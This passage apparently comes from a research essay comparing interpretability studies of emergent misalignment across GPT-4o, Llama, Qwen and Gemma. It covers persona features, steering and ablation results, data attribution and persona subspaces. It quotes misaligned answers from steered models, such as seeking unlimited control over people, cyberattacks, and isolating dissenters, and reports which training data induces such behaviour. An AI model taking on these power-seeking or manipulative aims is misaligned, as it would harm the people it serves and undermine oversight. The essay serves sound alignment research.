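Only the last theme appears in all three columns. Llama's ten features include none for sarcasm, and Qwen's include none for manipulation. The second row is also a weaker match than it looks, because in OpenAI's paper AntiGPT is a persona that a different model, o3-mini, mentioned in its written reasoning, while GPT-4o's feature 340 responds to sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense. The Llama and Qwen dictionaries are both open, so a researcher could match their features by activation to see how much agreement to expect between two models after the same fine-tuning.

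Steering produced similar behaviour in GPT-4o and Llama. Both teams used test questions from Betley and colleagues, so some of the answers are directly comparable. When the question offered one wish, GPT-4o's answer under the toxic persona feature was unlimited control over everyone's lives, while Llama's under its evil-persona feature was cyberattacks and a nuclear meltdown. GPT-4o's answer is more like one Llama gave under another feature, 16205, for psychological manipulation. The question there was what it would do as ruler of the world, and its answer was to control what people read and isolate anyone who disobeyed. As with Golden Gate Claude, similar answers don't show which Llama feature corresponds to GPT-4o's feature 10.

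The ablation experiment provides better evidence about the features' role than steering an ordinary model toward evil, because it removes something the misaligned model was using. Arditi and Chen set all ten features to zero at one layer of each misaligned model and sampled 64 answers to each of eight questions. Misaligned answers became much less common and the models stayed coherent, though some misalignment remained. Showing that these ten features in particular matter would also require removing ten others from the top 200 as a control.

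### What repeating the experiment adds

The two teams compared features by their reactions to the same kind of fine-tuning, so the link between the models doesn't depend only on the wording of labels. Arditi and Chen also measured Llama and Qwen just before the answer began, when the models had not yet written anything malicious that could have activated a feature for villains.

The fine-tuning also narrows the search. In the earlier label search example, about 13 unrelated features passed the threshold by chance, but among 200 features the expected number is 0.02. Any wrong candidates that remain are likely to be related to the right one, since fine-tuning on bad advice may well raise the activations of several features for unpleasant characters at once.

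Picking ten features from the 200 again depends on their labels. If a judge would call 1% of all the features in the dictionary relevant to misalignment, a random set of 200 would contain about two, and finding ten would be striking. At 5%, a random set would contain about ten. Arditi and Chen compared their chosen features with 100 random ones, but only to see how much each group had shifted. A better way to check the selection would be to mix the 200 shifted features with 200 others and have a judge pick out the relevant ones without knowing which group each came from.

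The agreement is more convincing because Arditi and Chen ran their experiments before they knew of OpenAI's result. A researcher who already knew about the toxic persona could probably find something like it in a list of 200 features. However, Arditi and Chen already suspected that emergent misalignment involved the assistant's persona, which is why they included chat text in the dictionary's training. They also wrote the post after reading OpenAI's paper, which may have influenced which features they chose to highlight.

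In reply to a reader, Arditi and Chen checked whether the result depended on a single training run by fine-tuning each model with three random seeds. In Llama, 145 of the top 200 features were the same in all three runs, including all ten of the chosen ones. In Qwen, 158 were the same, including five of the chosen ten. This shows that the fine-tuning has a fairly stable effect, but every run used the same dictionary. The earlier seed experiments suggest that a new dictionary might divide the same change in activations among different features.

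The text used to train the dictionary matters too. In a preliminary comparison on Llama, a dictionary trained only on pre-training text yielded substantially fewer features relevant to misalignment than dictionaries whose training data included chat. OpenAI still found its persona features with a dictionary trained only on pre-training text. This may be because its dictionary has 16 times as many features and was trained on over 200 times as much text.

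### Good advice raises the features too

A more serious objection comes from Arditi and Chen's own control. When they fine-tuned the models on good medical advice, many of the chosen features also became stronger, though less than with bad advice. They say they were surprised and confused that good advice had so much effect. With very low confidence, they suggest that chat training suppresses these features and that any further fine-tuning partly undoes the suppression. If that is right, part of the change they measured comes from fine-tuning in general.

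In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) designed their comparison to remove this part. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on subtly harmful answers and another on good answers in the same field, then subtracted the second copy's average feature activations from the first's. They did this for medicine, law and security in four open models, reusing Arditi and Chen's dictionaries for Llama and Qwen and Google DeepMind's for Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They also used OpenAI's 44 prompts and its measure of change.

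Several of Arditi and Chen's features passed this stricter test. Vetter and colleagues found four Llama features that could make a normal model misaligned while keeping its answers coherent. Three were on Arditi and Chen's list, and all three were among the 100 features that rose most in each of the three fields. A sarcasm feature, one of the five effective Qwen features, was also on Arditi and Chen's list.

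A random draw of four features from a top 200 with ten already marked would include three or more marked features only about once in 2,800 draws. The real result is less surprising than that, because both teams favoured features with sinister labels. Vetter and colleagues had read both earlier studies and deliberately looked for labels about jailbreaks, manipulation and sarcasm.

To test whether choosing features by label helped, they also steered three of the models with 50 random features from the same shifted group. In Llama, the best coherent misalignment rate averaged 0.06% for the random features and 2.22% for the chosen ones. The labels clearly helped, although 29 of the 33 chosen Llama features did not produce coherent misalignment. As with GPT-4o, how far a feature had shifted didn't predict how well it steered.

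### No single partner for the toxic persona

In the 2026 measurements, the Llama feature that best corresponds to GPT-4o's feature 10 depends on which property one compares. The evil-persona feature, 87027, is active on the right kind of prompt, but steering with it produced a misalignment rate of only 7.08%. The Llama feature with the highest rate, 24.58%, responds to grandiose praise and propaganda. The manipulation feature reached 20.83% and fits the part of OpenAI's label about dysfunctional relationships. Llama's dictionary seems to divide among several features what GPT-4o's has in one. Feature splitting ordinarily occurs in the larger dictionary, and Llama's is the smaller one, but the chat text in its training may have given it more features for such prompts.

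Gemma 3 has a more obvious candidate, feature 16410. Vetter and colleagues compare it with the toxic persona because it is active on requests for an evil or uncensored assistant. Steering with it made 62.08% of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning on bad advice made at most 35% misaligned. Feature 16410 promotes words for wicked character, such as "immoral" and "sadistic". But GPT-4o's feature 10 mostly promotes tokens about violent acts, and in that respect it resembles another Gemma feature, 10544, which promotes "killings" and "revenge". Steering with feature 10544 made only 12.5% of answers misaligned.

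An outsider could look for a closer match by using more than one kind of fine-tuning. OpenAI's paper shows how the ten GPT-4o features respond to different datasets. Obviously wrong advice tends to raise two of the sarcasm features, for example, while subtly wrong advice tends to raise the one for understatement. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes Llama on the same datasets and records each feature's rise after each of them. They could then correlate these rises with the published ones:

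$$r_{ij} = \mathrm{corr}_k\big(\Delta_i^{\text{GPT-4o}}(k),\ \Delta_j^{\text{Llama}}(k)\big)$$

where *k* runs over the datasets. This would give every pair of features a score without using labels. With wrong advice in eight subjects, in an obvious and a subtle version, plus insecure code, there are 17 datasets. That is enough to reject many candidates, but the best of 200 unrelated features would still reach a correlation of about 0.6 by chance. Related features that always rise together would remain indistinguishable.

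### Features that fall

The studies described so far mostly concern features whose activation rises after fine-tuning. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025), Tom Dupré la Tour used the same GPT-4o dictionary to study the 1,000 features whose activation fell most after fine-tuning on bad advice. Of these, many that could restore good behaviour relate to giving advice or answering questions.

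The feature that fell the most, numbered −1, was the best at restoring good behaviour. Raising it brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in all the misaligned models. The web passages that activate it most are instructional and explanatory, and in chats it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" feature. Lowering many of the best features in this group did little to make the original model misaligned, whereas the toxic persona feature can cause misalignment when raised and reduce it when lowered.

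An outsider can use this as a second test, since features of this kind should fall and the others should rise in a model that becomes misaligned in the same way as GPT-4o. Arditi and Chen measured very near the point in the text where feature −1 is most active, but they searched only for features that rose. Vetter and colleagues searched for both, and found that features for refusals, empathy and the assistant's identity fell in all four models. Raising a Llama feature for statements about the assistant's role cut misaligned answers in the medical model from 22.92% to 1.67%. The Llama feature therefore resembles feature −1 in its apparent subject, the direction of its change and its effect. However, raising it did not make Llama's incoherent answers rarer.

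### From features to subspaces

The open models also resemble GPT-4o in a case where fine-tuning fails to cause emergent misalignment. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed answers written by people, it gave misaligned answers only as it became incoherent, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated their persona features, and found many about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents produced almost no coherent misalignment, even after a language model had cleaned them up. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 on questions and answers that GPT-4o mini wrote from the same documents produced 10.42% misalignment, compared with 3.96% when GPT-4o mini worked from random documents. Material chosen with one Gemma model's feature also caused misalignment in the other Gemma model.

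These results strengthen the case that open models become misaligned in the same general way as GPT-4o. They do little to show which open-model feature matches GPT-4o's feature 10, because all the new measurements were made on open models.

Single features may also be too small a unit to compare. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that four unrelated kinds of bad training data draw on the same small set of directions in Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, and that these directions exist before any fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the model without fine-tuning raised it to as much as 45.4%. If several directions jointly represent the persona, two dictionaries could divide them differently and have no matching features, even if the models work alike.

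GPT-4o's persona features may form a group of this kind. Wang and colleagues report that the ten features' directions are much more similar to one another than those of random features, especially among the sarcasm features, and they publish all the pairwise similarities. An outsider could compute the same similarities for a set of Llama features and compare the two patterns without knowing GPT-4o's directions. With only ten features, though, they would first have to propose which Llama feature matches each GPT-4o feature, most easily by comparing labels.
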